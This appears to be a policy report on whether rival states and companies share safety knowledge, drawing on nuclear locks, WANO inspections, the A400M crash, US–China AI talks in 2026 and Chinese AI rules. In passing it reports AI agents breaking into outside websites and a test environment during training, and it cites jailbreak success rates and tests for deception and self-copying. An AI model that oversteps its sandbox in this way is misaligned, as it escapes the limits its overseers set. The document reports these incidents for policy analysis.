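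That result depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If a trailing developer can also cause one, sharing the method has the added benefit of making the rival's systems safer. The case for sharing is therefore strongest when a rival's accident could hurt everyone and the method does little to help the rival catch up. American officials weighed a similar choice during the Cold War, when they considered telling the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

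Export controls can exempt safety knowledge. In 2013, Wassenaar members agreed to control software for breaking into computers, along with the technology for developing it. Security researchers objected that the wording could also cover the reports they send to foreign companies about flaws in those companies' products. In 2017, the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. A similar exemption for AI could protect a developer that warns a foreign rival about a dangerous fault. But it would be harder to write, because the rival could also use a warning about a training flaw to build a better model.

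## Have rival blocs helped each other with safety?

Rival states have helped each other with safety even in very tense periods, but mostly by sharing methods they could describe without revealing how their weapons worked. More complicated methods seem to require engineers who already know and trust each other. *Keep your enemies safer* (Jeffrey Ding, 2024) reaches this conclusion by comparing four occasions when the United States could have helped another nuclear power make its weapons safer. The American motive for helping was largely selfish, since an unauthorized Soviet missile launch might have killed Americans.

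### Locks and sensors for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. American engineers developed the first ones around 1960, when the United States kept many nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, sometimes with only a few American soldiers guarding them. President Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons in June 1962.

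The early locks were fairly simple and had short codes. A four-digit code has 10,000 combinations, so a thief trying one every ten seconds could try them all in about 28 hours. Later locks disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. With a six-digit code and ten attempts, a thief has one chance in 100,000 of guessing it. But a skilled thief might open the weapon and run a wire around the lock, so engineers built the later locks deep inside the warhead. Explaining how to do this well requires revealing part of the warhead's design.

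An environmental sensing device is a switch that keeps a weapon from arming until the weapon has gone through the conditions of its intended flight. A warhead on a long-range missile accelerates hard, becomes weightless, then slows violently as it re-enters the atmosphere. If it can arm only after that sequence, a truck crash or a warehouse fire shouldn't set it off, and a thief who has the warhead but not the missile will struggle to use it. The principle is easy to explain, but building a switch that never closes too early and never fails in a war takes a lot of testing and detailed knowledge of the weapon.

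### Four decisions

The Kennedy administration shared basic methods with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech at an arms control conference. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites Ding's study and gives two reasons why this was possible: both countries clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and Americans could explain the early locks without giving away sensitive information about weapons. Soviet engineers later built their own locks, though it is hard to say how much they owed to American advice.

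The United States withheld complex methods from China between 1990 and 1999, although the two countries' nuclear experts had some contact. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China was a latecomer to nuclear science and civil nuclear safety and was eager to learn. American and Chinese weapons laboratories held exchanges from 1994 to 1998, mostly about guarding and tracking nuclear material. These ended amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

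Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and until 2003 the United States withheld complex methods from it too. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials worried that terrorists might get a Pakistani weapon, and they offered training and equipment for guarding the arsenal. But Pakistani officers didn't want Americans near the weapons, and they had reason to wonder whether an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable a weapon.

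The United States did share complex methods with Russia between 1994 and 2007. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement on exchanging technical information about the safety and security of warheads. Their weapons scientists had already been working together for several years. In 1988, American and Soviet teams visited each other's nuclear test sites to measure the size of an explosion at each, and in early 1992 the directors of the weapons laboratories exchanged visits.

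### Trust, proliferation or politics?

Ding argues that complex safety methods depend on tacit knowledge, so a written description isn't enough. Engineers have to ask questions, watch each other work and correct mistakes. These exchanges can easily reveal something about a weapon, so the side giving help has to trust the other not to exploit what it learns, and the side receiving help has to trust that the help isn't a trap. Regular contact between engineers builds this trust and presumably teaches them which subjects to avoid.

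| Country | Method | Earlier contact between engineers | Political relations | Did the US share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic | Little | Hostile | Yes |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Some, mostly on other subjects | Strained | No |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Very little | Sanctions, then a partnership against terrorism | No |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Regular since 1988 | Friendly at first, then worse | Yes |

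Another possible explanation is that American officials feared helping a country build better weapons. This fits Pakistan well, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers it recognizes from helping other countries get nuclear weapons, and Pakistan isn't one of those powers. A safe weapon is also easier to deploy, so a good lock might have encouraged Pakistan to keep its weapons ready for use. The explanation fits China less well, because the treaty recognizes both China and Russia, and both already had hydrogen bombs. But Russian designers had about as much experience as American ones, while Chinese designers had tested far fewer weapons and could have learned more from a careless remark. So proliferation risk probably explains part of the difference between China and Russia too.

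A third explanation is political risk. After China's army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, helping Chinese weapons scientists would have been hard to defend in Congress, and the scandal over the Long March rocket reviews made it harder still. Helping Russia was popular by comparison. The Soviet case seems to contradict this explanation, because relations were at their worst when McNaughton gave his speech, but describing a lock in public carried little political risk. Pakistan is better evidence against the explanation, because by late 2001 the United States was treating it as a partner and paying for other help with its nuclear security, but still withheld the complex methods.

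Trust is also hard to separate from politics because governments decide whether weapons scientists may meet. American and Soviet scientists got to know each other after relations improved under Mikhail Gorbachev, so even if their friendships mattered a lot, they may have been partly a result of better politics.

Four cases can't settle this. If each decision had been a coin toss, a rule chosen in advance would still have matched all four results one time in 16, and a match is more likely when a researcher can choose among many rules after seeing the results. All four cases also concern one country's decisions about one kind of weapon. Ding's argument plausibly explains how sharing happened, but it would be stronger with an example of a state that shared a complex method with a rival whose engineers it barely knew.

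The United States found a partial way around the problem with France in the 1970s. French weapons scientists described what they were trying, and American experts told them whether they were on the right track, an arrangement known as negative guidance. Loral's export staff proposed a similar compromise for the rocket review. France was an ally, though, and even a simple "no" from an expert can save months of work.

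### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

In civil nuclear power, rival blocs have kept in close contact for decades. In May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident, nuclear plant operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It set up regional centers in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Its members report incidents to each other, and teams of engineers from other plants, often from other countries, visit each member to inspect its operations.

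WANO's inspections work much like those of INPO, the American operators' institute, and neither organization can fine a company or close a plant. WANO began with exchange visits, built up its inspections slowly, and took until 2009 to inspect every commercial plant in the world at least once.

WANO could inspect civil power plants, but not reactors that drove submarines or made material for weapons. For its first two decades it focused on how people ran plants and largely did not review plant design. That limit mattered at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami flooded backup generators that the designers had put too low. The plant's owner, TEPCO, was a WANO member. Afterward WANO began reviewing some design questions and preparations for severe accidents, and decided to inspect plants at least every four years.

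An inspection like the early ones might have discovered that Chernobyl's operators had never learned the causes of the Leningrad accident, but it probably wouldn't have fixed their control rods. Inspections of AI developers could be useful within the same limits. Visiting engineers could check whether a developer monitors its training runs and has acted on past incidents, without seeing the model's weights. But militaries use some of the same AI models as private customers, so helping a rival improve its models could also improve its weapons, a risk that didn't arise from helping it run power plants better.

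### Which AI safety methods are easy to share?

Some AI safety methods can be copied from a description, as the three-point seat belt could. Volvo introduced the belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent for free, and an engineer at another company could see from a drawing how it worked. Similarly, an AI developer can advise a rival to test agents away from the live internet, to require two people to approve any transfer of model weights, or to keep an automated grader from rewarding break-ins. The rival can follow this advice without meeting the people who gave it, though nothing forces it to.

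Other methods probably need much closer contact. To find out why a model behaves well in tests but badly in use, an outside expert might have to work through the evidence with the engineers who built it. Protecting a model's weights against a foreign intelligence agency is similar, because a good adviser has to know where the defenses are weak. A rival would have good reason to refuse such help even if the offer were sincere.

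AI safety tools are easier to share than warhead safety technology because a developer can publish a complete program and anyone can run an exact copy. Britain's AI Safety Institute and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation have both released software for testing models, which a Chinese laboratory can use without a visit from the engineers who wrote it. AI models that write research code may further reduce what engineers have to teach each other in person. But a program that works on one model may need a lot of adjustment for another, and the people who wrote it often know best where it fails.

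Bucknall and colleagues ask how cooperation on each kind of safety research could hurt a country that takes part. They consider whether it would advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let the rival do deliberate harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They apply these tests to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | A main risk |
|---|---|---|
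| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about chips or security systems |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Countries may write standards that favor their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster for safety research | A partner may use it to build more capable AI |
| Evaluations | Testing a model's hacking ability | Testers may reveal weaknesses in national networks |

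They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows. Verification mostly checks claims already made, so a well-designed method can limit what an inspector learns. They compare such limits with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph each other's territory from the air but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

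Evaluations are harder to share because a tester tries to get the best possible performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and developers then put that instruction into their products. Sharing a technique like that would help a rival. Testing models for false or biased statements carries less risk because the testers don't need to know any national secrets.

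These are experts' judgments rather than measurements. They fit Ding's argument about protocols, which people can share in writing. They fit it less well on verification, because two rivals will trust a method for checking each other only if both have examined it closely, which takes long technical meetings. The 1988 verification measurements at the nuclear test sites gave American and Soviet scientists much of the contact that later made cooperation on warheads possible. Joint work on verifying AI could be worth doing partly because it could create similar contact.

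RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a more cautious lesson from the nuclear locks, suggesting that the United States may be safer discussing incident reporting and risk management than cooperating on technical work. It also stresses that contact between experts now can make cooperation possible later. These two recommendations are in some tension, because officials who discuss only these topics may not build the trust that engineers would need in a crisis.

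American and Chinese AI researchers start with more contact than their nuclear counterparts had. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and that China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. But most American safety research has no foreign coauthor, and university researchers often know little about companies' unreleased models.

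Expert contact can also outlast official cooperation. In 2016 China and the United States opened a joint center for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, reports that official work there has since broken down. Experts from both countries still met there in July 2026. Stanford researchers also worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, mainly on preventing nuclear terrorism. In *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (2023), Brandt and Hecker write that this project built on long relationships between the two countries' scientists.

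### American–Chinese talks in 2026

The United States and China held one official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to new talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Former American officials who supported the talks told the South China Morning Post that the meetings could give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). That argument may help persuade skeptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese engineers a reason to say as little as possible.

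On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a way for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Experts who spoke to The Straits Times thought the two countries could cooperate on shared weaknesses in cybersecurity and on managing crises, despite American accusations that Chinese companies were stealing AI technology (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

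Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel when they met at the White House later that week, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also described the talks as a way to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

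The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, a phrase that doesn't commit either country to a particular test or limit (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans to always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This sounds broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. A soldier who approves a hundred computer-generated targets in an hour is involved in a sense, and a rival has no obvious way to check whether the soldier looked at them.

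Chips remained in dispute throughout. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the arguments over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect the same day. The talks have continued, so the dispute over chips has not stopped the two sides from agreeing about warnings.

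Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in a 1971 agreement, promising to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Such an incident is easier to recognize than a dangerous AI failure, which may at first look like an ordinary software fault or a foreign cyberattack.

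A channel is also useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even a willing official can't pass on a warning that no company has given him. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI took almost three months to tell the Australian government. A similar break-in at a Chinese agency could go unreported for just as long, and Chinese investigators might discover it first and conclude that Washington had ordered it. Preventing that mistake would be a very good use of the channel, but American developers would have to report such incidents to their own government within days.

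The talks have so far dealt mostly with information that is easy to put into words. This is a sensible way to begin, and it resembles how the United States dealt with the Soviet Union in 1962. Exchanging testing practices could go further if it brings engineers together regularly, but an exchange of documents between officials probably won't prepare anyone to work on a difficult failure together.

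### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The signers also committed to sharing information about serious incidents, but on the details they promised only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help."

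The first list of signers, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries and ten companies and remained open to others. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, and nine companies, without Japan's Sakana AI. The wording also varied slightly, as the Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian text does not.

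The absences matter more than these changes. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, so some of its promises cover leading American developers. But no Chinese company is named among the signers or the non-signers, and without a Chinese signer the Paris Call can't do much to help rivals share safety knowledge. It is closer to a loose agreement within one bloc.

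### The UN appeal

At the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He said that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

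The next day the UN secretary-general told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted common methods for evaluating and verifying risks. The nuclear comparison supports only part of his appeal, because operators in rival blocs agreed to share incident reports and inspect each other's plants, but each country kept the power to license or close its own reactors.

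A binding framework within a year looks unlikely. At Shenzhen, four days before the appeal, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi risks little by taking this position while Trump refuses, so it isn't strong evidence that Beijing would accept foreign inspectors. Sharing information about near misses seems more achievable, because the two governments have already agreed in principle to warn each other about serious incidents. They could begin by agreeing on what counts as an incident and how soon a developer has to report it, since neither country would have to explain how its best models work to do so.

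## How have state-backed national champions handled safety?

State backing has not reliably made national champions more careful. Europe's A400M military transport had firm orders from seven governments, but its maker, Airbus, was under heavy pressure to deliver it. One aircraft crashed seven months after Airbus received a warning about a similar fault. Chinese AI companies face more binding national rules than American ones, but outsiders know much less about how well they comply.

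### Why states create champions

Governments usually create a champion because they don't want to rely on a foreign supplier that could attach conditions or refuse to sell. They may also want jobs, exports and skills that spread to other industries. Bego sees the same fear of dependence behind the current push for "sovereign AI", and notes that countries may accept higher costs or less mature technology to avoid it. Less mature technology presumably has more undiscovered faults.

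Airbus, the maker of the A400M, received most kinds of state support. Seven governments ordered 180 aircraft before any had been built. When the program ran over budget, they accepted higher prices and advanced €1.5 billion, to be repaid from exports. By 2015, France, Germany and Spain together owned about a quarter of the company.

The safety argument for national champions is that a company with guaranteed orders doesn't have to beat a rival to market, so it can delay a delivery to run another test. The argument against them is that the state shares the blame when a product fails if it chose the company, funded it and perhaps owns part of it. Officials then have a reason to hide the failure, as in the Soviet nuclear industry. Both arguments could be right, because a protected company might build carefully and still hide its mistakes.

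### Secure orders and a bad contract

The A400M contract of 2003 gave the governments unusually little control. They agreed with the company on a price, a delivery date and large penalties for lateness, then mostly left it alone. In the French Senate report *Rapport d’information sur le suivi de l’A400M*, Auban, Reiner and Gautier (2012) call this approach "eyes on, hands off" and consider it particularly unsuitable for such a complex aircraft. The approach omitted a $500 million program to reduce technical risks and discouraged the governments and the company from discussing problems. The French defense ministry acknowledged in the National Assembly's *Question écrite n° 59851* that the states had less control than in other weapons programs.

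Politics also affected the choice of engine. Pratt & Whitney Canada initially bid 20 percent less than EuroProp, a consortium of European engine makers. According to DW's *With Engine Contract, Europeans Takes Care of Own*, Airbus's parent company gave EuroProp time to improve its offer, citing the contract's "political dimension," and then chose EuroProp. The defense ministry later told the French National Assembly that the manufacturer had chosen the engine itself. That may be formally true, but the manufacturer knew its customers wanted a European engine.

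Auban and colleagues add that the companies divided the work by nationality, although the contract was deliberately written not to require this. Some firms took on parts whose technology or certification procedures they had not mastered.

The first flight was in December 2009, almost two years late, and the first delivery to France slipped from 2009 to 2013. The program went €6.2 billion over its original budget of €20 billion. The company absorbed €4.2 billion of this, while the governments paid €2 billion and waived €1.2 billion in penalties for lateness.

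The company was unlikely to lose its customers, but it lost money on the contract and could lose more with further delays. The case therefore only weakly supports the idea that national champions can be patient. A contract that paid for extra testing might have worked better, although cost-plus contracts have their own problems.

In 2012, the senators wrote that the program's difficulties were over. By May 2015, Airbus had delivered only 12 of the 174 aircraft on order.

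### The Seville crash

On May 9, 2015, a new A400M built for Turkey took off from Seville on its first flight, with six Airbus employees on board. Three of its four engines stopped responding properly within minutes. The aircraft crashed in a field, killing four of the crew.

Each engine's computer needs a data file made for that engine, called its torque calibration parameters, to interpret the engine's measurements. Airbus workers had accidentally erased the files for three engines while installing software on the ground. *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) explains that the installation failed at first and that the next upload did not restore the files.

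The computers then froze the power to prevent further damage, as they were designed to do for a fault in a single engine. Reuters' *A400M probe focuses on impact of accidental data wipe* cites a person familiar with the project who said nobody had expected the fault in three engines at once. According to the article's sources, the power froze at maximum, but air traffic controllers told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet. When the pilots reduced the thrust, the three engines dropped to idle and stayed there.

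The crew could not see the problem before takeoff because the A400M gave no cockpit alert on the ground. The first warning came at 400 feet. Regulators had reviewed this design in 2014 and accepted it because they thought failure was unlikely and the installation procedure included extra checks.

In October 2014, the engine makers warned Airbus and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that installation errors could erase engine data and that technicians might not notice before takeoff. Spanish investigators later concluded that the response was insufficient and that the warning should have led to a fuller risk analysis. Although the engine makers had worried about human error and the investigators classified the actual failure as technical, a simple check that the files were present would presumably have caught either one.

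It is unclear whether delays contributed to the crash. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Airbus Confirms Engine Failure on Military Plane Crash in Spain* (2015) repeats a claim by unnamed industry sources that Airbus had skipped tests to make up for lost time. DW's *Did computer bug cause A400M crash?* (2015) reports that an Airbus executive admitted to a serious quality problem in final assembly, but that is not an admission of haste. The parts of the investigators' report that Hepher describes don't settle the question.

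Airbus and the engine makers disagreed over who should have installed the software on the A400M. The engine makers said that civil rules gave them this authority, while Airbus said that military rules gave it to Airbus. Both sides had an argument because the A400M is a military aircraft with a civil safety certificate. AI companies that sell the same model to armies and private customers could easily create similar confusion.

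### Who investigated, and what did they reveal?

Spain first appointed a civilian team of transport and defense ministry experts to investigate the A400M crash. The team withdrew within days because it was unfamiliar with the aircraft's military features, and the military accident agency, CITAAM, took over (Defense News, *Spanish Air Force Takes Over Airbus A400M Crash Probe*, 2015). Spain was a customer, a part-owner of Airbus, the host of the assembly line and the investigator. Spanish officials also took Airbus's side in the dispute over the software, arguing that civil rules didn't apply at a defense facility.

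Different groups learned very different amounts about the fault.

| Group | What it received | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus and EASA, before the crash | The engine makers' warning | A full analysis of the risk |
| The crew | A warning only after takeoff | Any alert on the ground |
| Airbus, after the crash | Confirmation from the flight recorders after about three weeks | Earlier access to the data |
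| Air forces with A400Ms | Instructions for checks and a safety directive from EASA | Some of the crash data they wanted |
| The public | Company statements and leaks | The investigators' report |

Some of the delay had ordinary causes. The flight recorders went to a judge in Seville, as the Macau Daily Times reported, and French specialists then had trouble reading them. Airbus's chief executive still complained that the Spanish authorities were withholding the data, according to SiliconANGLE (2015).

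EASA confirmed that it had sent A400M buyers an unpublished directive. Its *Explanatory Statement for Absence of AD document*, which accompanies a later A400M directive, says that such directives go only to the manufacturer and the military authorities because no A400Ms are in civil service. Withholding them probably did little harm to the people flying the aircraft, who received them, but it could prevent engineers at other companies from recognizing the same weakness in their own software.

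CITAAM finished its report in the summer of 2017 and kept it confidential. The Aviation Safety Network's accident database lists only news, social media and unofficial sources for the crash. A later case suggests that this secrecy wasn't special treatment for Airbus. In its *Resolución derecho de acceso a la información pública* (2019), the Spanish Ministry of Defence refused to release CITAAM's report on the crash of an American-designed F-18 fighter because a criminal case was still open.

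The rules for investigating and reporting accidents may therefore matter more than who owns the manufacturer. In 2012, French civil investigators published a full report on the crash of an Air France Airbus that killed 228 people, although the French state owned part of both Air France and Airbus. The US Air Force also published a report on the Osprey crash off Japan, so even military accidents don't have to stay secret.

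The states also took precautions rather than simply protecting their champion. Britain, Germany, Turkey and Malaysia grounded their A400Ms, and Spain suspended test flights of newly built ones for about six weeks. Airbus soon said that operators had no reason not to fly, but Britain's air force asked CITAAM for more data first, according to AIN's *Faulty Engine Control Software Caused A400M Crash* (2015). The grounded air forces had only a few A400Ms and could still use older transports, so grounding them was less disruptive.

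### China's arms groups and its AI team

China's arms industry also consolidated, but the government owned the companies and ordered the mergers. In 1999, Beijing split its five main arms corporations into ten, partly to make them compete. It then reunited the aircraft makers in 2008, two nuclear companies in 2018 and the shipbuilders in 2019.

Outsiders can't tell whether these mergers affected safety, because China does not appear to publish military accident rates like the American ones. In September 2024, American officials said that a new Chinese submarine had sunk beside a pier in Wuhan a few months earlier. The shipyard belongs to the merged shipbuilding group. Analysts had first noticed the accident in satellite photographs, and Beijing did not confirm it. One accident can't show how a merger affected safety, but this one shows how little a state may reveal about a champion's failure.

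The Chinese government chose its AI champions from among private companies. In 2017, the science ministry gave four of them the lead in different fields: Baidu in self-driving cars, Alibaba in smart cities, Tencent in medical imaging and iFlytek in speech. This "national team" had grown to 15 companies by 2019.

The list did not predict today's leading developers well, since it included Alibaba but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. China's AI industry therefore looks much less like a few protected arms makers than the phrase "national team" suggests. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China.

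The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has good reason to keep its AI developers private, because a takeover could drive away researchers and slow the companies down. It also reports no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in military work. An American official claimed in 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military, but the public evidence is thin. If the Review is right, Chinese developers currently resemble defense contractors less than OpenAI does.

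### What Chinese rules require

China still has no single national law on AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Instead, it has narrower rules, first on recommendation algorithms and then on synthetic media and generative AI. In 2026 it introduced or put into effect rules on AI agents and on AI companions that imitate people, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

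Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but companies that need a regulator's approval have good reason to follow it.

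An earlier version from 2024 asked companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and required acceptable answers to 90 percent of a random sample of at least 1,000. The risks included discrimination, violations of privacy and content that undermined the political system. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* points out that a related draft standard on training data also treats criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety problem. So a model could count as safer under these rules without becoming less likely to cause an accident or help an attacker.

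The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. OpenAI's agents broke into outside websites during internal training and testing, and the rules would probably not cover a similar incident at a Chinese laboratory.

China's official guidance now covers more dangers. The country's cybersecurity standards committee added loss of control to its list of risks in September 2025, according to China Briefing's *China’s Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a state media article, describes a change from listing risks to managing them throughout a system's life. By October 2026, another framework had warned that AI might begin to accelerate its own development. These frameworks are advice to companies, so they are better evidence of officials' concerns than of developers' practices.

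### What Chinese developers do

The registration system is clearly in use. By March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered, and in a campaign that spring the internet regulator took action against about 3,500 AI products. Much of this enforcement concerned fraud, unregistered services and forbidden content, so it isn't good evidence about advanced risks. The regulator also doesn't publish the companies' test results.

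Chinese state-backed institutions do some of their own testing. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a think tank under China's industry ministry published a full set of security tests of coding models in November 2025. But the body that represents China in international AI safety discussions did not appear equipped to test frontier models independently when Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied it.

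The most detailed Chinese risk framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organization. They published it in July 2025. It sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for dangers that society should not accept. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models for abilities such as hacking, deception and copying themselves, and found that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. The tests are evidence of practice at one laboratory, but they don't show that DeepSeek or Alibaba would stop a release at the same thresholds.

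Commercial developers have mostly made promises about safety. Zhipu joined American and European companies in signing safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set that December. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release, but neither set gave outsiders a way to check whether companies kept them.

In September 2025, the American government's AI testing center reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Even so, a gap that large probably reflects a real difference in safeguards at the time. The result also suggests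 that strict content rules don't necessarily protect a model against misuse.

More recently, Thorbecke discussed a breach of a test environment involving Kimi K3, a Moonshot model. So Chinese agents seem to cause some of the same problems as American ones. But no Chinese developer appears to have published a series of incident reports like OpenAI's, so the two records are hard to compare.

### Beijing's statements in November 2026

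China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced on November 3 that it would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. It also said that countries should work together on AI's safety challenges and develop standards jointly, according to Sina's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标准* (2026). The agency had already called for AI legislation and faster work on preventing AI risks in a report earlier in the year, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*.

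The essay that appeared later that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, was more surprising. It warned that AI could go through an "intelligence explosion," develop goals that conflict with human expectations, and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the essay doesn't call for slower development and that some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

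Chinese developers have not become noticeably more cautious in public. The same post reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea." The statements do make it easier for Chinese officials and researchers to discuss loss of control openly. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of these risks. A final law that covers internal testing, or a Chinese developer that delays a model because of a safety test, would be better evidence of change.

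### Mistral and Helsing

Europe's AI champions have also said more about safety than outsiders can confirm. France's Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, which called for a published safety framework by February 2025, but it missed the deadline. In May 2025 a security company, Enkrypt AI, reported that two Mistral models were much more likely than leading American ones to produce dangerous chemical and biological information. Enkrypt sells safety products, so it had an interest in finding problems. In July Mistral signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks. Helsing, a German defense company that makes AI software and attack drones, says that it works only with democracies and that a human remains involved in critical decisions. Those limits on customers and use don't show how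 often the software fails.

### The pledge not to arm robots

Robot makers resemble arms makers more closely than AI developers do. They sell physical products that can injure people directly, and a government can stop those products at the border. But an ordinary customer can buy a walking robot and attach a gun to it, so its use is harder to control than a fighter aircraft's.

In an October 2022 letter, six companies promised not to arm their general-purpose mobile robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' plans "when possible." Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics were based in North America, ANYbotics in Switzerland and Unitree in China. The promise was a safety norm shared across the two blocs, and no government had ordered it. But the letter created no inspections or penalties, and the companies did not object to the weapons that states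 already used.

Robot dogs that looked like Unitree's have been armed despite the company's promise. In 2023, US Marines fired a rocket launcher from one, and in May 2024, Chinese soldiers showed one with a rifle during an exercise with Cambodia. Unitree said that it did not sell to the military. Both armies could have bought the robots through dealers, so Unitree may not have broken its promise, but the promise could not keep its robots unarmed.

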